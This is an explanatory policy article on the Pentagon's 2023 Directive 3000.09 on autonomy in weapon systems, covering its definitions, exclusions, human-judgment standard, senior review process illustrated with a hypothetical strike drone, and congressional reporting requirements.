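# What the Pentagon's 2023 Directive on Autonomous Weapons Covers and Leaves Out

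## What the directive is and what changed in 2023

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main US military policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, first issued it in November 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It sets standards for designing, testing and using these weapons, and requires three senior officials to approve some of them before development and again before use. President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The Pentagon had published no replacement by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is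 the latest known version.

### Legal status

The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rule that governs Pentagon directives, defines a directive as a document that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's own components. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary must approve a directive of this kind. Anything the Pentagon wants to require of the public or of other government agencies must go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, approved the 2023 directive, which binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It places no direct duty on weapons manufacturers, which meet its requirements only because their customer, the Pentagon, has to.

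In February 2019, for example, the Army published a notice to industry about ATLAS, a targeting aid meant to help ground vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The word "engage" suggested a machine that fires on its own. Within eleven days, the Army had added a paragraph stating that the program was subject to the directive and that policy had not changed (C4ISRNET, *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons*, 2019).

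The Pentagon can also rewrite or cancel the directive. Its standard timetable for reissuing a directive is 160 working days, or 192 with an optional extra legal review, not counting drafting. Offices can ask for a faster schedule, and the Secretary can set policy by memorandum outside this process. Congress has no vote on the text, and two laws that require reports to Congress leave the substance of the policy to the Pentagon. The first, passed in 2023, requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The second requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

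The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive does not put any type of autonomous weapon off limits. Senior officials can still stop the development or use of a particular weapon by refusing it at review.

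### Why the Pentagon wrote it, and why it reissued it

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary, signed the 2012 version on 21 November. It was the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). It appeared two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released their own report.

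The 2012 version had the fairly narrow stated purpose of reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted it, told C4ISRNET in 2019 that it gave the department a process for thinking through and reviewing autonomous weapons. In his view, it did not settle the Pentagon's broader policy on autonomy and human control. Bob Work, Deputy Secretary from 2014 to 2017, went further and called the text more descriptive than prescriptive. On his reading, it recorded the kinds of weapon that existed in 2012 and added a procedure for testing new ones. Outsiders often took it for an ethical code, which helps explain why so many later found it either reassuring or inadequate.

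A change in May 2017 only updated titles and references. The pressure for a real revision came partly from the calendar. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), the office in charge of directives had to start cancelling any document published after March 2012 once it reached its tenth anniversary, unless someone obtained an extension. For the 2012 version that date was 21 November 2022. The directive therefore had to be either updated or cancelled, as Kahn, in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, pointed out when the Pentagon announced its plan to revise. The reissue came about two months after the anniversary. (The 2026 rule is looser and tells offices only that they "should" update or cancel within ten years.)

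The department had also changed. The 2012 version required approval from three officials, including the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, but the Pentagon split that post in two in 2018. Gregory Allen gave this as the obvious example of a needed update in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 2012 text did not mention the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office it created in 2022.

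Horowitz gives two further reasons for the revision. The war in Ukraine had shown the military value of AI-enabled weapons, since jamming can cut the link between a remotely piloted aircraft and its pilot. People also misread the 2012 version. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon secretly had killer robots, while many Pentagon officials believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Before the revision, no part of the department had triggered the full review process, as Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

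### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do after activating them, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that in its autonomous mode circles over a region for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals that match a library stored on board. When it detects a match, it flies into the source, usually an air-defense radar, without anyone having chosen that particular radar beforehand.

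An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let its operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Sailors normally control it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages the threats by itself.

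A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks. Most modern guided missiles are semi-autonomous. When a pilot fires an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at an enemy aircraft, the pilot has chosen the target and the missile uses its radar to home in on it. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself, as long as the operator chooses the target.

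Machine learning appears in none of these definitions, and a weapon can be autonomous without it. Allen notes in the CSIS article that traditional software is enough for some military applications, and the Harpy is decades old. Horowitz estimates in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Autonomous weapons as the directive defines them are therefore an established technology, and the policy questions concern their spread to new targets and settings.

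### Scope and exclusions

Paragraph 1.1 applies the directive to the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether "kinetic", such as an explosion or a bullet, or "non-kinetic", such as jamming.

The senior review begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, so it does not regulate research, prototyping or experimentation. Horowitz holds that this is true of the whole directive, but the design standards apply somewhat more broadly, because paragraph 1.1 lists design, development and testing among the activities it covers. An engineer who ignores those standards in a prototype breaks no approval rule but may have to redo the work later.

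The same paragraph then lists seven things to which the directive does not apply:

1. cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
2. platforms that carry no weapons, with or without a crew
3. munitions without guidance
4. munitions that the operator steers by hand, for example by laser or wire
5. mines
6. explosive ordnance that has failed to detonate
7. autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

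An excluded system falls outside the directive entirely, including its rules on testing and interfaces, whereas an exempt weapon, such as the Phalanx in its defensive role, skips the senior review but must meet every other requirement.

The excluded items have little in common. An unarmed surveillance drone is excluded because it cannot fire at anything. Mines are also excluded, although a mine explodes without an operator choosing the victim at that moment. The seventh item was not in the 2012 version. It may only spell out what was already true, since the directive has always been about weapon systems. But it means that whether the directive covers a piece of military software depends on the definition of "weapon system", and the glossary refers readers to a separate Pentagon dictionary for that term.

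### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The general standard, in paragraph 1.2, is that every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording unchanged from 2012. Scharre (2023), in a set of line-by-line notes on the new text titled *NOTEWORTHY*, writes that a change would have been very significant because the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

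The directive does not define "appropriate". The closest thing to an official explanation is an August 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. It calls the word "a flexible term" and says the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. On its own, such a flexible standard would rule out very little. Most of its practical meaning comes from the more specific requirements the directive attaches to it.

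The first of these is testing. Developers have to verify hardware and software and then try the weapon under realistic conditions, and the services have to prepare training and doctrine for it. These measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version required them to "ensure" it, and Scharre describes the new phrase as a softer requirement. The glossary is similarly flexible, defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. No test program can guarantee how a weapon will perform against countermeasures it has never faced, so the 2012 wording required more than testers could deliver. Under the 2023 wording, officials decide how much confidence is enough. The directive gives no figure, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering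 responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography. That seems correct, but the commander decides the bounds, and the directive gives no maximum for either. A patrol of several days over a large stretch of open sea could satisfy this requirement if the commander intends it.

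The weapon's operator interface must be understandable to a trained person. It should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre connects this addition to deep learning, which underlies most current AI and often produces results that are hard to explain.

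Finally, the people who authorize, direct or carry out the use of these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Horowitz thinks most of this restates requirements that every US weapon must already meet. On that view, the directive's real addition is an extra review of certain weapons by senior officials.

### The phrase "human in the loop"

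Debates about military AI commonly describe human involvement in terms of a loop, and the Congressional Research Service matches the three usual expressions to the directive's categories. The human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selects the targets. The human is "on the loop" with a supervised weapon, watching and able to intervene, and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one.

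The directive uses none of these expressions and does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz writes that "this omission was intentional." The structure of the text supports this, because it defines a class of weapons that engage targets without further action by an operator and sets out a procedure for approving them. If a general rule required a person to select each target, there would be no such weapons to approve. The Congressional Research Service also states that the human-judgment requirement does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop.

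Horowitz illustrates the difference with an imaginary air-to-air missile, fired where communications do not work. A commander has authorized the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, finds a target with an image-recognition algorithm and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts the commander's and operator's decisions as human judgment, though both come before the missile finds a target. The example is a fair guide to what the directive permits, but others may think it involves too little human judgment, especially where civilians could be present. Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would be a harder case because it could meet a variety of circumstances and targets.

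Pentagon officials still describe a different rule. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a person operating the weapon "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The official also spoke of keeping a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Read charitably, the second remark fits Horowitz's distinction between two loops, since some commander always approves a mission and sends forces into the field, even if no one approves each shot. But that distinction does not support the first remark, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention from that person.

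The mistake predates the 2023 directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit on lethal force against people and thought it well within current policy. In the CSIS article, Allen wrote that Pelini "is simply wrong" and that the directive expressly exempted some weapons of the kind Pelini's office dealt with from senior review. Belief in the rule may keep officers from proposing weapons they are free to propose, and it leads legislators and members of the public who share it to rely on a safeguard that the directive does not contain.

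In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the United States does make a firm commitment of this type. It promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

The revision left the central standard and the basic categories in place. Most of what the Pentagon changed concerns how the process runs.

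| | 2012 version | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Same wording |
| Reviewers before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Reviewers before fielding | Same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
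| Flow chart | None | One page, to show whether a weapon needs senior review |
| Working group | None | Advises weapon programs and supports the reviewers |
| AI principles | None | Five principles from 2020, binding on AI in these weapons |
| Person in charge of the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |

The working group and the flow chart address a practical complaint about the 2012 version. Scharre recalls that it outlined a review without making clear how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it. No step in the acquisition process required a program office to raise the question. The 2023 directive specifies where offices should send requests and requires them to document any finding that a weapon does not need review. Senior leaders, not the working group, make the decisions. The group's job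 is to assemble the information they need, as Horowitz explained to reporters in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

The 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator". This didn't change the meaning or open the role to software, because the glossaries in both the 2012 and 2023 versions define an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service was still quoting the old phrase in March 2026.

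A less noticeable change, to the definition of target selection, may matter more. The 2012 version defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 directive defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Read literally, the definition changed from deciding to picking something out. Suppose a commander orders an attack on any enemy bomber in an area, and a drone finds one. A lawyer could argue under the older wording that the commander had already made the selection, but the newer wording makes it easier to say that the drone did.

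The AI principles require that the Pentagon's use of AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, in part, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the aim was to hold AI in autonomous weapons to the same guidelines as the department's other AI, even though autonomy and AI are not the same thing. The directive also requires testing whether the AI in a weapon is robust and whether engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. That is accurate for AI in general but overlooks these provisions on AI built into a weapon.

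The text grew from 15 pages to 24, and a second article in Breaking Defense concluded that the revision had turned a vague review into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. On the day of its release, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change." Critics largely agreed that the policy had not changed much, but they were unhappy with that. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) describes the new text as a revision rather than a radical change, and as an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The organization did credit the Pentagon with being serious about having policies and processes in place.

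## A new autonomous strike drone: the two senior reviews

Suppose the Army wants a new attack drone. Soldiers will launch it from a truck toward an area 20 kilometers across, where they believe the enemy has hidden mobile missile launchers. The drone will search for up to two hours without a radio link and dive into the first vehicle that its image-recognition software classifies as a launcher. The soldiers choose the area and the type of target, but nobody picks the particular vehicle.

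This imaginary drone is an autonomous weapon system because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. Under paragraph 1.2.c of the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must approve it before formal development (the development review), and three must approve it again before fielding (the fielding review). These approvals are in addition to those that other Pentagon rules require for any weapon.

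### Whether the drone needs a senior review

The directive includes a flow chart for any weapon that an office proposes to develop formally or to field. It has four screening questions, and a "yes" to any of them means that the weapon needs no senior review:

- Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it a supervised weapon that protects bases, or vehicles with people on board, from fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles?
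- Is it a supervised weapon that protects remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment, not people?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment?

Every answer is no for the launcher-hunting drone, which is new, attacks instead of defending, and carries an explosive warhead. The chart therefore leads to the senior review. If the officials approve, the Army may proceed under the normal acquisition rules. If they refuse, the chart ends at a box labeled "Do not develop or field the system."

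If the drone also had a mode in which it sent video to a soldier who then chose the target, the Army would still need approval, even if it expected to use the autonomous mode rarely. Paragraph 1.2.c covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

The Army answers the screening questions about its own drone, so it makes the initial judgment about whether the drone needs review, though it must document any exemption. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons that need approval, and it gives no central office the job of checking every program. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who determines whether a weapon needs a review.

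### The officials who decide

The development review is up to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. At the fielding review, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Because the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman decide both times, the process has some continuity if the finished drone differs from the one approved on paper. However, several years may pass between the reviews, and other people may hold the posts by then.

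The Army sends its request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which belongs to the Under Secretary for Policy. All three officials must approve, so any one of them can stop the drone. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and does not require them to explain it publicly. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

### The development review

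The officials must verify seven things before the drone enters formal development. The directive mostly leaves open which documents will prove them. For this drone, the requirements and the likely evidence are as follows:

1. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the way the Army plans to use the drone. The Army would have to show who draws the search area, who decides that launchers are probably there and civilians are not, and what those people know at the moment of launch.
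2. The drone must keep to the limits on time and area that its commander and operator intend. Without a radio link it cannot get further input from an operator, so it needs a timer, a geographic boundary that holds even when the enemy jams satellite navigation, and a safe way to end its flight.
3. The design and the planned use, taken together, must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The evidence would include the software's targeting logic, such as how certain a match must be before the drone attacks and what happens when a bus is parked beside a launcher. Limits on where soldiers may send the drone would count too.
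4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity must make failures less likely and less harmful. Engineers would present an analysis of what could go wrong, from a warhead that arms too early to an enemy who captures a drone and alters its software.
5. The Army must have plans for testing the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The required standard depends on how much harm a mistaken attack or a hijacked drone could do. A serious plan for this drone would involve decoys, camouflage and civilian trucks that resemble launchers.
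6. Because the drone uses AI, the Army needs plans for following the Pentagon's AI principles and its strategy for putting them into practice. These would cover the origin of the training images and the search for bias, for example in a model that has learned mostly from pictures of deserts.
7. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review together with the Pentagon's General Counsel. A central issue would be whether soldiers can use the drone in a way that distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, as the law of war requires.

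Because the Army has not yet built the final drone, it needs only plans to meet the testing and AI requirements, and the legal review is preliminary.

How hard it is to satisfy the officials will depend heavily on the target. Horowitz can more easily imagine proving that a weapon works against ships or aircraft than against individual people. His rule of thumb is that current AI suits "cleaner" battlefields. Missile launchers fall in between because they are large and distinctive but can be hidden among other vehicles. They would be a much easier case in a desert than in a suburb.

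### The fielding review

Some years later, the Army has a finished drone and wants to give it to combat units. The officials must now verify another seven things:

1. The Army must have demonstrated that the drone's capabilities, interface, doctrine and training let people exercise appropriate human judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The most convincing evidence would be exercises in which ordinary soldiers plan the missions without help from the manufacturer's engineers.
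2. The safety, anti-tampering and cybersecurity features must be in place. The Army also needs a monitoring system to notice changes in the environment, the incoming data or the way units use the drone that could cause failures. It might, for instance, compare recent mission recordings with the conditions in the original tests.
3. Tests must have assessed how well the drone performs under realistic conditions, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The officials would expect figures on missed launchers and wrongly identified vehicles, along with a timed demonstration of a software fix.
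4. Operators and commanders must have, and actually use, training and doctrine that explain what the drone's autonomy can and cannot do. If the software confuses snow-covered cranes with launchers, the manual has to warn of it.
5. The interface must meet the directive's general standard of clarity for trained operators. Since this drone has no radio link, they have to check its status and set its functions before launch.
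6. The use of AI in the drone must be consistent with the AI principles. The plans from the development review no longer suffice, so the Army would need to show the records and test results that came out of them.
7. Lawyers must have completed the full legal review, again with the General Counsel.

The list for fielding has no separate entry for limits on time and area or for risks to non-targets. The general policy still requires those limits, and realistic tests should reveal attacks on the wrong vehicles, but the directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks. The three officials therefore decide how much proof the Army must provide.

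The senior officials' ability to check that proof may have weakened. The Pentagon's independent testing office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to cut its civilian staff from 126 authorized posts to 30 and gave it a week to let its contractors go, according to a Government Accountability Office review described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, but a smaller office can examine fewer tests, which would leave the senior officials more reliant on the service that wants the weapon.

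There is also reason to doubt that programs consistently follow the AI principles. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included weapons for target recognition. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that, according to officials, such projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. This does not mean that a weapon passed a senior review despite breaking the guidelines, but it does suggest that the officials who conduct the reviews should ask for evidence of compliance.

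### The working group

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group does the preparatory work for these decisions. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair. The other members represent the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, the General Counsel, the testing office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and four parts of the Joint Staff that handle strategy, communications and cyber matters, force structure, and law. Only government employees and active-duty service members may belong, so a drone manufacturer cannot join.

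The Army could consult the group long before the development review. On request, the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval and helps identify potential problems. It might point out, for example, that the drone has no reliable way to end its flight when it leaves the search area. Horowitz called the group "essentially a clearing house" for people with such questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

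The directive gives the group no power to open a review of a program that has not asked for one. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group seemed useful because the issues are complex, technical and dependent on context, but that much would depend on its members and how the Pentagon used it.

### Changes to an approved drone

An approval covers the drone as the officials reviewed it. The directive lists five kinds of change that can require a new approval: algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, and likely enemy countermeasures. If a change is substantial enough to put the modified drone outside the earlier approval, the drone has to pass both reviews again.

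The directive gives no examples. Applied to the launcher-hunting drone, its wording would probably lead to these results:

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the software on more pictures of the same launchers | Probably not, unless the drone's behavior changes substantially |
| The Army adds fuel trucks to the list of targets | Probably, because the target set is different |
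| Units want to use a drone approved for open desert in a city | Probably, because the environment is different |
| The drone gets a new mission of attacking air-defense radars | Probably, because both mission and targets are different |
| The enemy starts using a kind of decoy that nobody had expected | Possibly, if it differs substantially from the countermeasures in the original review |

Much depends on the breadth of the original approval. If the officials approved the drone for "military vehicles in any terrain", that approval might cover both the fuel trucks and the city. The directive does not say how narrowly officials should define an approval or who decides whether a change is substantial. In practice, the Army would have to raise the matter itself or ask the working group.

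Changes to the drone require new testing more often than a new review. Once the drone has passed its initial operational tests, any further changes need appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could alter a weapon's operating state and so require new testing. Retraining the drone on familiar launchers would therefore mean new tests, even if the drone did not go back to the three officials for review.

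The fielding review requires the drone to be quick to reprogram, but a substantial change to its algorithms requires two new approvals from senior officials. The earlier approval would probably cover a fix that restores the behavior officials approved, but not an update that gives the drone new abilities, even if engineers can install it quickly.

Older weapons can also need a review for the first time. Suppose the Army has flown a remotely piloted drone for ten years and now wants to install software that chooses targets. The directive treats the modified drone as an unapproved autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch notes that rules of this kind could answer an earlier criticism that the first armed drones escaped proper review because the military had initially deployed them unarmed for surveillance. Regional and other combatant commanders must also prevent their forces from using or modifying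 a weapon without senior approval when the directive requires it.

### Work before formal development

For the largest acquisition programs, formal development begins at Milestone B. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of technology maturation, the stage in which engineers reduce the main technical risks. By then, engineers may have spent years building and flying prototypes.

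In January 2023 Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning science and technology work. Breaking Defense pointed out that even the most advanced autonomous weapon programs were then at that stage. These included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with piloted jets, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships. So the Army could let its drone find and destroy empty vehicles on a test range without approval from any of the three officials, though the directive's design standards would still apply.

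A late review gives the officials a reasonably definite design to judge and spares them from reviewing the many experiments that never lead to a weapon. But the Army may already have a preferred design and a manufacturer by the time it submits the drone. If the officials object to the targeting logic, changing it will cost more than it would have at the start, and they may feel some pressure to accept it. The working group can give advice earlier, but only to offices that request it.

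The Army cannot avoid review by calling the drone a prototype. Placing a weapon into operational use counts as fielding whatever the acquisition method, and this expressly includes prototypes from technology demonstrations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but the Army would need approval before sending six experimental drones to a war zone to attack real launchers.

The text is less clear about whether those six drones would also need the development review. It requires both reviews for a weapon the Pentagon will develop and then field. This suggests a finished drone bought from an ally, or a prototype that never entered formal development, might need only the fielding review.

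### The public record

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a senior review. Human Rights Watch traces the statement to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), an article on the Army's ATLAS program. The Congressional Research Service also wrote that year that no weapon was known to have gone through the process.

Breaking Defense later offered two possible explanations for the absence of reviews. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any program that did had received a waiver. Confusion over the 2012 version may also have kept some offices from proposing an autonomous weapon or requesting a review. The absence of reviews is therefore weak evidence of how strict a review would have been.

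After the 2023 reissue, the Pentagon stopped giving even this much information. Five days after the directive took effect, an official told a briefing for civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop a similar answer that September. When asked again, the spokesperson had nothing to add about weapons that had gone through the review process or were still in it, and did not explain why. Secrecy about a particular drone is understandable, since an enemy could use the details to prepare countermeasures, but that reason does not obviously apply to the total number of reviews.

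The review process may have been in use by August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and added that the matter was "not unclassified". The expert named no weapon or outcome, so the remark is weak evidence that at least one review had begun.

Outsiders were particularly interested because of Replicator. Deputy Secretary Hicks announced the program in August 2023 to field thousands of inexpensive, expendable drones within about two years and keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the program was likely to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

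Replicator did not necessarily involve thousands of weapons like the imaginary strike drone. Hicks said that its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems, and the directive supports the distinction. An unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the directive, while an armed drone whose operator picks each target needs no senior review. Knowing how many drones are in the program is therefore not enough to determine how many required senior review.

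Congress responded to the lack of information with the law that requires yearly reports through 2029. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described the proposal against the background of the Pentagon's silence about specific weapons. The enacted provision, U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The Secretary of Defense had to send the first report to the defense committees by 31 December 2025. Each report must list lethal autonomous weapons that:

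- senior officials have approved for use, with the dates
- have received a waiver, with the dates
- are under review
- did not win approval

The initial report must cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considers relevant, so it could show whether the first senior review took place before or after 2023. In the act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress included a later provision, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which extended the lists of waivers, pending reviews and refusals to include legal reviews. It also requires separate notice of each waiver.

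These reports must be unclassified, but they may have a classified annex. Section 1066 requires the Secretary to send them to committees but not to publish them, so the public may not see them. No public copy of the first report appears to have come out by early December 2026. The law also does not require the Pentagon to describe the officials' reasons or any changes they demanded. Because the list of approvals covers weapons approved "for use", a drone that has passed only the development review might not appear on it.

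In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons. According to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, the Pentagon removed another source of information that August when it ended its public reports on weapons testing.

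The department has also been setting up new organizations for this kind of technology. Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, Williams reported in July (*Under new management*, 2026). He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If these efforts produce more armed drones that choose their own targets, the senior officials will have more reviews to do.

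### A green light or a real check

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they could now see the steps and criteria in advance. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was more critical. She said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons within existing legal and ethical rules.

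Horowitz partly agrees with this description, though he approves of the result. He calls the criteria "a simple checklist" and argues that they don't unduly burden a service with an effective and lawful weapon. He also thinks the extra review can build trust among the troops who would use the weapon, especially if they are hesitant at first.

Others have described the review as a demanding safeguard. Writing for CSIS in 2022, before the reissue, Allen called it "incredibly rigorous". In June 2026, after the president ordered an update of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that disrupting "rigorous reviews" could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego also worried that an enemy might manipulate weapons the Pentagon had fielded too hastily to cause such incidents, hoping that allies would then restrict US access to bases or airspace.

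The text partly supports both views. A known procedure makes the strike drone easier to propose, and a well-designed weapon could meet every criterion. But the Army must twice persuade three officials from different parts of the Pentagon, any of whom can refuse. Horowitz's word "checklist" makes the process sound more mechanical than it is. Officials must judge whether a drone sufficiently accounts for the risk to a nearby bus, and strict and lenient officials could reach different answers from the same test results.

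The annual list of weapons that were not approved would be useful evidence of how strict the officials are, but an empty list would be ambiguous. It could mean that the officials approve everything, or that the services fix or abandon weak proposals after talking to the working group. In the second case, the review would be changing weapons without a formal refusal.

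## A munition sent after a tank formation: where semi-autonomous ends

The launcher-hunting drone needs two senior reviews because nobody picks the vehicle it attacks. If the Army changed the design so that the drone sent back pictures and a soldier picked the vehicle, the drone would be semi-autonomous. Under paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the directive, it would not need either review, provided it had no other mode that the Army intended to use autonomously. It would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, but avoiding the reviews gives program offices a reason to keep a weapon semi-autonomous, or at least to describe it that way.

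### What software may do and what the operator must do

A semi-autonomous weapon may contain a great deal of automation. The glossary lists functions that software can perform:

- finding, tracking and identifying potential targets
- cueing, which means pointing out potential targets to the operator
- prioritizing targets that the operator has selected
- timing the shot
- homing in on a selected target

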